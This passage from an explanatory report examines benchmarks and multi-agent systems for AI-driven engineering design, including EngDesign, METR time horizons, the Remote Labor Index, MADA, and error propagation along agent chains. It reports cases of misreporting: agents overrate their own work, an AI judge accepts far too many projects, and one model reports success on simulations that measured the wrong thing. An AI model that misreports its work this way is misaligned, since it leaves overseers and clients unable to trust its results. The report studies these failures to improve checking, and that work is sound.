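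In the bookshelf example from the beginning, an agent would make a physical error if it entered the weight of the books in kilograms instead of newtons. The formula would then give a sag of 0.4 mm for the 15 mm board instead of 4.0 mm, and the board would pass easily. The arithmetic is correct and the answer has the right units. To catch the mistake, the agent needs to know roughly how far a thin, fully loaded shelf should bend, or estimate the sag another way. Xu and colleagues' chief engineer missed a similar warning sign when four different wing profiles produced identical noise estimates.

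EngDesign is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that measures, among other things, how well models can predict physical behaviour. Guo, Li and colleagues presented it in *Toward Engineering AGI* at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, mechanical systems, robotics, control and electronics. Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks, and faculty experts reviewed them. Each task comes with a reference design that meets all the requirements, which proves that a solution exists.

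Comparing a model's text with the reference would be a poor way to score designs. Take a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many settings will do the job, so a good answer may share no numbers with the reference, while an answer that differs in one digit may make the temperature swing wildly. EngDesign tests what the design does instead:

1. The model fills in a form with its reasoning in one field and its final design values or code in another.
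2. A program extracts the design and runs it in a simulator or another test script for that field. For a controller, the script can measure how fast the temperature responds, how far it overshoots and how close the system is to instability.
3. The script compares these measurements with the requirements and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log of what happened.

Partial credit distinguishes a stable controller that responds too slowly from one that doesn't work at all. But a simulation tests only the properties someone thought to include. EngDesign also doesn't test whether a model can interpret a brief, because its tasks state their goals and limits exactly.

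In the original results, OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of the time, while the older GPT-4o passed 15.7%. The top scores by field were 50% on structures, 28.6% on mechanical systems and zero on analogue circuits. These field scores are rough. The mechanical score, for example, comes from only seven tasks, with three attempts at each. The models were also inconsistent. Even o1, the most consistent, succeeded on all three attempts for only 62% of the tasks it solved at least once.

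In the main test, the models submitted designs without seeing how they performed. Guo and colleagues also ran 71 of the tasks with feedback, giving the model its scores, measurements and error logs before it tried again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of them. Feedback had a similar effect on Luo and colleagues' beams and frames. The analogue circuits still failed after ten rounds, so feedback does not fully replace knowledge of the subject.

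The researchers also sorted the errors of three models by hand. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up 58 to 67% of the errors, depending on the model. Others came from reusing a textbook solution that didn't fit or from inventing facts. Only 6 to 9% were mistakes in calculation, so giving those models a better calculator would have fixed little. All these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models and are now out of date, but the scoring method is still useful because newer models can be tested on the same simulations.

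### Staying on course through long work

An agent on a long job has to remember its goal, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. When it fails, it may repeat the same repair, stop halfway or solve an easier problem than the one it received. Drawings of the same design can also be inconsistent. Scale Labs mentions a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next.

The best-known measure of this skill is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

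METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays experts to do the work and averages their successful times. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

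In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later data suggested a faster pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results in April 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The timing of the warning suggests that the best models had reached the limit of the test.

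The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) has 228 tasks in its current set, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for just five of those. With so little data, the choice of statistical method affects the results. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

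The earlier growth may also have been more uneven than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

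None of this measures engineering design directly. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons differ hugely even within computing. It compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with estimates for the same models, extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is shaky, because METR didn't measure those horizons itself and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a 12-hour horizon on tidy software tasks doesn't show that an agent can be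 trusted with 12 hours of ship design.

### Why half the time isn't enough

Structural design needs agents that almost always succeed, because getting only half of the beams right would be dangerous. The tasks agents can complete that reliably are far shorter than the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which they succeed half the time.

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Putting both figures into the formula above gives a β of about 0.81. The same curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute, though this is an extrapolation and could be well off. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to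 the others, so newer models should do better at every level of reliability.

On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. No number of retries would have raised its success rate much beyond two thirds, whereas five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Retrying also requires a way to identify the successful attempt. An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore be very useful for proposing bracket shapes that a reliable simulation will test, but useless for deciding which loads the simulation should include.

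### Whole commissions: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests all of these skills together, except dealing with the client. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects by professional freelancers, in fields that include architecture, CAD, video and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and half took less than 11.5 hours. The agent receives the original brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

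The best agent at launch passed 2.5% of projects. In the latest results, from July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Part of the rise comes from giving the newer agents more time and money and adding a separate critic agent, which inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

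The Center for AI Safety gives examples from architecture and product design but no separate rates for them. For the bathroom commission, the client supplied a scanned plan from the land registry, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the new bathroom. The newer AI models drew visibly more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best, but neither its bathroom design nor its ring would have been accepted as finished work. The overall rate of 15.8% may well be too high for these fields, since the successes at launch were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

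The agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon doesn't fit this kind of work. Agents finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours, such as coding or digital art, and failed at others that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear. Someone planning a chain of agents therefore can't tell from a task's length alone whether an agent can do it. A dimensioned bathroom plan may be a short job for a draughtsman and still be beyond the agent.

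The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order but was far too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to notice the fake bathroom picture, and an agent that struggles to operate CAD software will also struggle to do this.

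Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance fee of $633 and a median of $200. Most projects stayed below the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but it excludes the cost of having people find the one acceptable result in six.

Even a much higher score wouldn't mean that agents could replace a design office. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much professional work depends on earlier decisions and on other people.

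Newer models show similar results on other kinds of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models on 122 long professional tasks with verifiable results, drawn from 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had an average score of 77.4% but fully passed 45.9% of the tasks, so it often gets most of a job right without finishing it correctly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

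## Running the cycle of geometry, simulation and revision

Agents that get most of a job right can still reach a good design if they find their mistakes and try again. Luo and colleagues' feedback loop did this for beams and frames. A beam needs only a few formulas, but for a part with a complicated shape, the agents have to build the geometry, divide it into small cells, simulate it, read the result and decide what to change. Each step depends on the output of the one before.

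### One cycle, step by step

One example is an L-shaped aluminium bracket with one leg bolted to a wall. The other leg is an arm 100 mm long and 30 mm wide that carries 500 newtons (the weight of about 50 kg) at its tip. The bracket must use as little metal as possible, but the tip may move by at most 1 mm and the stress may not exceed 125 newtons per square millimetre anywhere.

The next step is the parametric geometry, a shape that software builds from a short list of numbers. The agent can change the thickness of the arm, which starts at 10 mm, and the radius of the inside corner, which starts at 2 mm. Changing a number is much safer than moving thousands of surface points by hand, but the agent can only find designs that the list allows. If no number adds a diagonal brace, the agent will never discover that a brace would be better.

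A meshing program then divides the solid into a mesh of small cells. A program called the solver calculates how each cell pushes on its neighbours. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer, so a sensible mesh might have 3 mm cells along the arm and 0.5 mm cells around the inside corner, where the stress changes quickly. The mesh file must also mark where the bolts hold the bracket and where the load acts. CAD programs often renumber a part's faces when its shape changes, so a load on "face 12" may end up on the wrong side in the next cycle. Giving the face a permanent name, such as "tip", avoids this.

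Suppose the simulation gives a movement of 0.97 mm at the tip and a highest stress of 150, at the inside corner. The agent should check these figures before acting on them. It can check the movement with the hand formula for a simple bar, 4FL³/(Ebt³), where F is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of aluminium (about 70,000), b the width and t the thickness. The formula gives 0.95 mm. To check the stress, the agent should halve the cell size at the corner and simulate again. If the corner were perfectly sharp, the calculated stress would keep rising as the cells got smaller, so the figure would depend on the mesh and could not be used to judge the bracket.

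The movement is acceptable and the stress is too high only at the corner, so the agent increases the radius to 6 mm and doesn't change the thickness. It also records the stress it expects, say 120. If the next simulation gives 119, the agent has probably understood the problem. If it gives 150 again, the mesh may still have the old radius.

| Step | Handover | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
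| Requirement | Requirement sheet | Loads, limits with units, the quantity to minimise, and which numbers are guesses |
| Geometry | Design file and CAD solid | Every parameter with its allowed range, names for the faces, the volume of metal |
| Mesh | Mesh file | Cells, cell sizes at the critical places, quality tests, the faces that carry loads and supports |
| Simulation | Result files | Stress and movement throughout the part, whether the solver finished, which design and mesh it used |
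| Reading | Digest of results | The score, the margin on every limit, and where the worst values are |
| Proposed change | New design file | The changed values, the reason and the predicted result |

The stent redesign described earlier, in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had carefully planned handovers. The agent wrote a short design file that listed only the values it wanted to change from the defaults. A check that needed no simulation then built the part and measured it, so no two-hour simulation was wasted on an impossible shape. The digest gave the strain (how far the metal stretches) in every bend, under the same names as in the design file, so the agent could see which values to change when a result was bad. The agent could also open the full result files and analyse them with its own code.

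It predicted each design's score before the simulation. The score started at about 0.160, and the predictions were off by 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. They could hardly have been more accurate, because rebuilding and remeshing nearly the same design changed its score by up to 0.003. As a precaution, the researchers ignored any difference below 0.004. Many optimisation studies could benefit from a similar threshold.

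They also had to word the limits carefully. A stent gets shorter as it expands, and in early trials the model sometimes proposed a longer stent, which shortens by a smaller percentage but is no better, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

### MADA at the US national laboratories

The Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) runs this cycle on a supercomputer. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built it with colleagues at Sandia and Los Alamos, and have described it in two papers on fusion energy research. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, in which three agents share the work.

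The geometry agent turns a description in ordinary language into commands for a meshing program. Language models aren't reliable with such specialised commands, so the agent first looks up the relevant pages of the manual. It also can't judge a shape reliably from pictures, so for one of its two meshing programs it gets a text list of every point, edge and surface, with positions, sizes and connections. If a command fails, the agent gets the error message and can look up other pages and try again.

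The job management agent prepares the input files, submits the simulations to the supercomputer's queue and tracks which ones are waiting or running and which have finished or failed. This work is routine, but with hundreds of simulations it takes up much of a researcher's time.

The inverse design agent works backwards from the desired result to a design that should produce it. When a batch of simulations finishes, it calls a small program that reduces each set of output files to one score. The agent then ranks the designs, looks for a pattern and proposes the next batch, which goes back to the job management agent. All the agents see a summary of each result. Another component uses the conversation so far to choose which agent acts next. Menon and colleagues warn that every handover adds delay and a chance of miscommunication.

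The earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, October 2025), used a slightly different team, with a planning agent in charge and a separate agent for editing simulation inputs. The task was to improve a capsule of fusion fuel. MADA ran about 3,000 simulations and used them to train a surrogate model. The inverse design agent then used the surrogate to test up to 20 designs per round, looked at the resulting graphs as images and chose the next designs. By the ninth round, every design it tried was above the predicted threshold for ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction sustains itself.

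That shows an agent can improve a design by looking at graphs, but not that this is a good way to do it. Shachar and colleagues say a more traditional optimiser would also have succeeded. They prefer the agent because it can explain its choices and because experts can redirect it in conversation. The scores in this search came from the surrogate, so they are predictions of what the full simulation would give.

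In the smallest of the March 2026 paper's three studies, the agents ran 40 full simulations to reduce an instability at the boundary between two materials. They spread 20 designs across the whole range, then placed 20 more around the best one, a search simple enough for a fixed script. The score improved by 10%, from 4.1 to 3.7, and the study took about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues say comparable studies typically take an expert days, mostly spent writing scripts and reading output files. They didn't time an expert, but the estimate is believable.

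Another study used a surrogate and compared the agents with a conventional optimiser that follows the slope of the score downhill. Many of the optimiser's 100 runs from random starting points got stuck at designs that were better than their neighbours but not the best overall. All five of MADA's runs found the best design in fewer than 40 evaluations. This result is less impressive because the best design was a flat boundary, which a model with some knowledge of physics could guess. On the reverse task, making the instability as large as possible, all five runs settled on the same good design and missed the best one.

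The largest study used about 1,800 full simulations of a design with ten settings. Eight were continuous, and the other two each had a few fixed options. After an initial sweep of 200 runs, MADA proposed two large studies around the two best designs. It also proposed two small studies that swapped the fixed options between those designs, to test whether the good results came from the options or from the other settings.

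| Study | Runs | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial sweep | 200 | 0.0244 |
| Around design A | 1,000 | 0.0202 |
| Around design B | 420 | 0.0204 |
| Design A with B's options | 120 | 0.0329 |
| Design B with A's options | 60 | 0.0179 |

The smallest study found the best design, 27% better than anything in the initial sweep. The swap behind it was a good idea, and the agent could explain it to the experts who had to approve the runs. But genetic algorithms, which create new designs by mixing the values of good ones, make such swaps all the time. Menon and colleagues argue that they had no direct baseline because no other system combines all of MADA's functions. A genetic algorithm with the same 1,800 runs would still have been a useful comparison.

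MADA needed approval before each follow-up study. In early experiments, fully autonomous agents had wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. The agents also made fewer errors when each tool did one narrow job and rejected impossible values.

### Car designs and landing gear

The four car design agents in *AI Agents in Engineering Design* (Elrefaie, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cover more of the path from idea to simulation than MADA does, but they revise less. The styling agent turns a sketch and a few words into realistic pictures. The CAD agent finds similar cars in a database of 8,000 designs, or blends two of them into a new shape. The meshing agent prepares this shape for an airflow simulation. The simulation agent looks up stored results or uses a surrogate to predict the drag, the force of air resistance on the car.

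The researchers say this cuts parts of the work from weeks or days to minutes. Much of the time is saved because the database already contains a full airflow simulation for every car. A new shape has no stored result, so it needs either a new simulation or the surrogate.

A conversation in the paper shows that a mesh can pass automatic quality tests and still be too coarse to capture the airflow. The meshing agent reported that its first mesh met all the quality limits. An engineer found the transition between large and small cells too coarse, and the agent added 17% more cells. The engineer then noticed that the mesh was still too coarse behind the car, where the air separates from the body and much of the drag arises. The final mesh had more than three times as many cells as the first. All three meshes passed all ten automatic tests because those tests check whether the cells have acceptable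 shapes.

On 1,200 cars not seen in training, the surrogate predicted the average differences between body types very well. Between two of the types, the full simulations gave a difference in drag coefficient of 0.065 and the surrogate gave 0.066. Its predictions for individual cars fluctuated more. Elrefaie and colleagues consider this acceptable because the overall trend is right. That's fair for choosing between a saloon and an estate car, but an optimiser refining one car has to compare nearly identical shapes.

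In *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2025) replaced this arrangement's coordinating language model with a fixed order of steps to make the system more stable. They also let the agents build a new 3D shape from a picture, so the result doesn't have to resemble a car in the database. Their surrogate takes about two seconds per car and explained 97% of the variation in drag, about the same as the one Elrefaie and colleagues used.

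The weak point is reconstructing the shape from a picture. The reconstructed shapes overlapped the true ones in only about 20% of their combined volume. This measure is harsh, since a small shift can greatly reduce the overlap, and the older methods in the comparison did slightly worse. The 97% applies to clean models from the database and is weak evidence of the accuracy for a car that an agent has reconstructed from a picture. The researchers tested the sketches, the shapes and the drag predictions separately, and didn't report any case of the agents redesigning a car because its drag was too high.

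DesignAgent, described in *An LLM-based multi-agent system to assist early-stage product design and evaluation*, does complete the cycle. Its agents interpret the requirements, produce a 3D prototype, simulate its strength and use the results to revise it. The test consisted of 104 simulated design sessions on three types of drone landing gear. The system was more than 90% accurate on its core tasks, and 84.3% of its revisions made meaningful use of the simulation results. In a separate user study, it led to more accurate designs and a lower workload than the baseline systems.

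These figures measure how sensibly the agents behaved, not how good the landing gear was. An agent that thickens a leg after reading that the stress is too high has made a meaningful revision, even if the leg ends up twice as heavy as necessary. DesignAgent, MADA and the agents from Elrefaie and colleagues can't be ranked against each other because each has its own task and measure of success.

### Choosing between a full simulation and a surrogate

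Suppose a full simulation of the water flow around the ferry's hull takes six hours and costs $30, and the yard can run ten at a time. Testing 2,000 hull shapes this way would cost $60,000 and take 50 days. Training a surrogate might take 200 full simulations, after which each prediction costs almost nothing. With another 20 full simulations to verify the best hulls, the work would cost $6,600 and take five and a half days.

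If the yard wants to test only 100 shapes, simulating them all costs $3,000, which is less than using the surrogate. In general, with T simulations for training and V for verification, a surrogate saves money only if the search would otherwise need more than T + V full simulations, which is 220 here. The surrogate becomes more worthwhile if the yard can reuse it for the next ferry.

Training each of MADA's surrogates took more simulation than a single search would have needed without one. The surrogate in the March 2026 paper needed 1,024 simulations of about 30 minutes each, or 512 hours in total, and then answered in a hundredth of a second. One MADA run with 30 evaluations would have needed only 15 hours of full simulation. The surrogate was worthwhile because the researchers used it for many runs, including the 100 by the conventional optimiser. In October 2025, the agent tried at most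 about 180 capsule designs on a surrogate that had taken some 3,000 simulations to train. Simulating those designs directly would have taken far less computing, though the surrogate could still have been worthwhile if people went on to use it for other questions.

Language models may need very few trials, which can make surrogates less necessary. The stent agent was limited to 15 simulations, too few to train a useful surrogate for a part with 1,650 adjustable values.

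### How a search exploits the surrogate's mistakes

Surrogates' errors are a worse problem than their cost. An optimiser looks for the design with the best predicted score, but a design can score well either because it is good or because the surrogate is wrong about it. The harder the optimiser searches, the more of these errors it finds.

Suppose 1,000 hulls all have a true drag of 100, and the surrogate's predictions scatter randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest prediction will be about 84 on average, so the optimiser will appear to have found a 16% improvement that doesn't exist. With only ten hulls, the lowest prediction would average about 92. In practice the problem is often worse, because surrogates are least accurate for designs unlike those they were trained on, and searching for a better design tends to lead the optimiser towards them.

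Han, Yang and Kang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach*, observed this drift in the design of an electric motor. The goal was to reduce iron loss, the power that the motor's steel core wastes as heat. When the search relied on the surrogate alone, the predicted loss fell round after round, but full simulations of the same designs showed that the true loss fell at first and then rose slightly. In a related test with two goals, low loss and high torque, the researchers tried to simulate 57 designs that the surrogate had rated among the best, but 28 could not be simulated because their geometry was invalid.

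The remedy is to run the most promising designs through the full simulation. In the hull example, the simulation would give values of around 100 for the 20 hulls with the lowest predictions, revealing the surrogate's error. The optimiser then adds these results to the training data and searches again with a corrected surrogate. For MADA, Menon and colleagues recommend checking the top candidates with full simulations, and in their surrogate study such simulations confirmed that the search had found the right region.

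Rerunning only the best candidates still misses good designs that the surrogate wrongly rates as bad. Han and colleagues' system therefore also simulates designs about which its surrogate, a set of five small neural networks, is uncertain. If the networks disagree strongly or predict large errors, the system runs a full simulation and trains them on the result. The table compares this method with others, each limited to evaluating 300 motor designs.

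| Method | Best true loss (watts) | Full simulations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation of every design | 86.4 | 300 | 11.1 |
| Surrogate only | 129.5 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Surrogate, with full simulation above a fixed level of uncertainty | 92.5 | 136 | 5.1 |
| The same, with a language model adjusting the level | 87.2 | 144 | 5.3 |

Mixing full simulation with the surrogate gives nearly the same quality as full simulation alone in less than half the time. When each method had 200 full simulations instead, the mixed methods did better than full simulation alone, reaching about 59 watts compared with 105, because the surrogate let them consider many more designs. With only 100 full simulations, the mixed methods did worst of all, because 50 training examples were too few even to estimate the uncertainty properly.

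That uncertainty estimate can also be far too low for the most promising designs. In one run, the search found a group of motors with much lower losses, for which the surrogate's estimated uncertainty was about 27 watts but its actual error was about 110 watts. The system detected the discrepancy because it compares the two figures after every round, and it scheduled more full simulations for the next one. It could not have made that comparison without some full simulations of motors in that group.

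### What the language model adds

In all of these systems, the solver calculates the physics, and in several a conventional optimiser searches for better designs. Much of their success therefore comes from software that engineers have had for decades. To find out what the language model adds, researchers have to remove it or replace it with something simpler.

The stent study did this most thoroughly. It gave Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, the same starting design as the agent and the same number of simulations, 15. Tosca reduced the strain score by 10% and then stopped improving, while the agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, reduced it by 32%. Tosca lowered the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which was its objective, but strain built up next to the parts it had to leave fixed. It moves points on a part's surface and can't change overall proportions such as strut length.

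Tosca did much better when it started from a redesign by the language model. The model had proposed this redesign in a single reply, with simpler, more even bends, and it was 7.5% better than the original. Tosca brought the total improvement to 20%. The model seems to be good at choosing a new concept, and the optimiser at refining it. The comparison isn't final, because Tosca ran with standard settings and the researchers accept that an expert might get better results from it. The agent also ran on the stent only twice, including sessions in which the researchers were still developing the system.

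They also tested where the model's ideas came from. When they removed all mention of physics and left only the numbers, its proposal brought no gain and just avoided a quirk in how the simulation held the stent in place. The first idea therefore relied on knowledge from training. Later in the process, they secretly shuffled the results between bends and asked the agent to predict which bends would be under the most strain in the next designs. Of its 18 predictions, 14 matched the worst bends in the shuffled data and one matched the worst bends in the real data. When the agent had the real results, 12 of 18 predictions were right. It was therefore using the results it received, although the experiment was small.

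The advantage shrinks on simpler problems. The researchers also optimised a single bend with four adjustable values. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next trial, improved it by 8.6 to 15.4%. Language models that used their full budget improved it by 10.1 to 22.3%, but only one of the six models beat the optimiser's typical result in at least two of its three sessions. An engineer who has few values to adjust and can run enough simulations can reasonably use Bayesian optimisation.

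In the motor study, the language model contributed even less to the search, adjusting only the level of uncertainty that triggers a full simulation. In one comparison, this lowered the final loss from 58.5 to 57.5 watts and saved eight of 177 simulations. With two goals and a set number of full simulations, a fixed level worked better than the language model's adjustments. Han and colleagues' system also has a backup rule that follows the same logic without a language model, and testing that rule would show whether the model adds anything.

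The model was more useful before the search began. The user had given no reliable ranges for the motor's 12 dimensions, and only 28% of the first 100 designs had valid geometry. In the others, parts overlapped or stuck out of the rotor. An agent read the error records and a statistical analysis of which dimensions caused the failures, then narrowed the ranges. After three rounds, 84% of new designs were valid. This took seven minutes with a small open-weight model running on the researchers' own computer. A programmer could write a script to narrow the ranges, but would need a new one for each kind of part.

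MADA's benefits are probably similar. Its searches may be no better than an optimiser's, but researchers can describe a study in ordinary language and get the meshes, simulations and rankings without writing scripts for each one. They still have to build the tools that connect the agents to each program, which Menon and colleagues say takes the most effort when setting up the system.

People also did the most important preparation for the stent by deciding which numbers describe its shape, which loads the simulation applies and what counts as a good result. In a separate test, the researchers asked six language models to set up a simulation themselves for a simple bar whose best design was already known. Five produced a working study in most of their attempts. The weakest model accepted simulations that ran without errors but measured the wrong thing, and reported success.

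## How errors spread along a chain and how to catch them

A simulation that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing does more damage in a chain of agents than with a single agent. The next agent treats the result as fact and sizes a part from it, another agent draws the part, and soon the same mistake is in a dozen files that are consistent with one another. How often this happens depends on the reliability of each step, the number of steps and the checks between them.

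### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten steps all succeed only 60% of the time, and fifty steps only 8% of the time. For a fifty-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

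Now add a check at every handover that catches a fraction c of the errors and gives the agent one more try. A step can end well in two ways. Either the agent gets it right the first time, or it makes an error, the check catches it and the second try is right. The chance of success per step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × c × p.

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.9, q is about 0.993, and the whole chain succeeds with probability q^n.

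| | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 8% |
| Check that catches 30% of errors | 69% | 16% |
| Check that catches 90% of errors | 93% | 70% |

The 30% row is a guess at what happens when the check is a second language model with the same blind spots as the first. In that case, reviewing every handover helps only a little.

A good check also makes some failing chains stop instead of delivering a wrong design. Of 100 ten-step chains with the 90% check, 93 succeed, about two stop because a step failed the check twice, and about five deliver a wrong design as finished. With the weak reviewer, about 30 deliver a wrong design with the reviewer's approval.

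*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formal limit on failures for agents that work in parallel and have their results combined at the end. If n agents are each equally likely to make an error, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. If a coordinating agent detects and repairs a fraction d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times by the same reasoning.

Kim and colleagues compared 260 arrangements and found that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked their output. Taken at face value, these figures mean the coordinator caught about three quarters of the errors. This supports central checking but doesn't confirm the formula, because 17.2 is above the theoretical ceiling for any team of fewer than 18 agents, and because they counted errors in the agents' logs, not failed results.

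### Where real chains break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, that any error ruins the design, that the check never rejects good work, and that a second try is as reliable as the first. Real chains violate all of these assumptions to some extent.

In the ferry's weight loop, an error in the first guess roughly halves on every pass, so a bad start does no lasting harm. Many parts also have a safety margin that absorbs small mistakes. Errors with a common cause can also make a run with no errors more likely. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when the steps always succeed or fail together. When such a chain fails, though, every step is wrong in the same way, so comparing the steps doesn't reveal the error.

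Retries usually help less than the formula assumes. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and an agent that has misunderstood how wind loads a roof will probably misunderstand it again. If the second try fixes only half of the errors that the good check catches, the success rate of a ten-step chain drops from 93% to 76%.

Retries also take time that the agent could have spent on its first attempt. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 26 long engineering tasks, including CAD, concrete buildings and an electric aircraft. On five of the tasks, the paper compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever half-length result did better in the tests available to the agent. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher out of 100.

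Later agents can also make an error worse by building on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, agents that were trying to agree moved towards the midpoint of their estimates, much as the ferry's hull and weight agents might settle on 1,650 tonnes. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how often chains go wrong in these ways.

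### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the causes of failure. The researchers collected logs from seven popular multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks, mainly in programming, mathematics and general computer use. Six human experts helped label the failures, which the researchers sorted into 14 types. Experts who labelled the same logs separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model then applied the same labels to a larger set of logs (1,642 in the latest version).

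| Group | Share of failures | Most common types | What it might look like in the ferry design |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, disobeying the task specification | The agents design a ferry for 36 cars instead of 40 |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification | The engine agent works out that it needs 1,200 kilowatts and writes 900 in the file |
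| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking incompletely, stopping too early | A check confirms that the hull file opens but never compares weight with buoyancy |

Repeating steps was the most common single type of error, at 15.7%. Earlier versions of the paper give somewhat different shares, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The systems also ran on models that are now old, and current agents probably repeat steps less often.

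The 24% understates how much checking matters. If an agent designs a ferry for 36 cars and the design reaches the client, the original mistake is counted in the first group, but every later check missed it too. Many of these systems' checks were superficial. In one case, the reviewing agents confirmed that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall objective, one system's success rate rose by 15.6%, a good result for one extra step, though many failures remained.

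A newer study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), examines what agents tell each other over several rounds of discussion. It allows a failure to have several causes, which is more realistic than assigning it only one, and proposes using its categories to give early warning. But it mainly analyses runs that ended in a wrong answer. A warning system also needs data from successful runs, because the same communication lapses may be common there.

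Some failures are simpler and come from output in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) found that these made up between 22% and 57% of failures, depending on the test, in one multi-agent system running on a small open-weight model. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, and an ordinary program can catch nearly all of them.

### What each check can prove

The checks below are ordered from the narrowest question to the broadest, not by reliability. A solver's result is much stronger evidence than a language model's opinion.

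| Check | What a pass establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File validity | The next program can read the file, and the solid is closed | A perfectly valid part of the wrong size |
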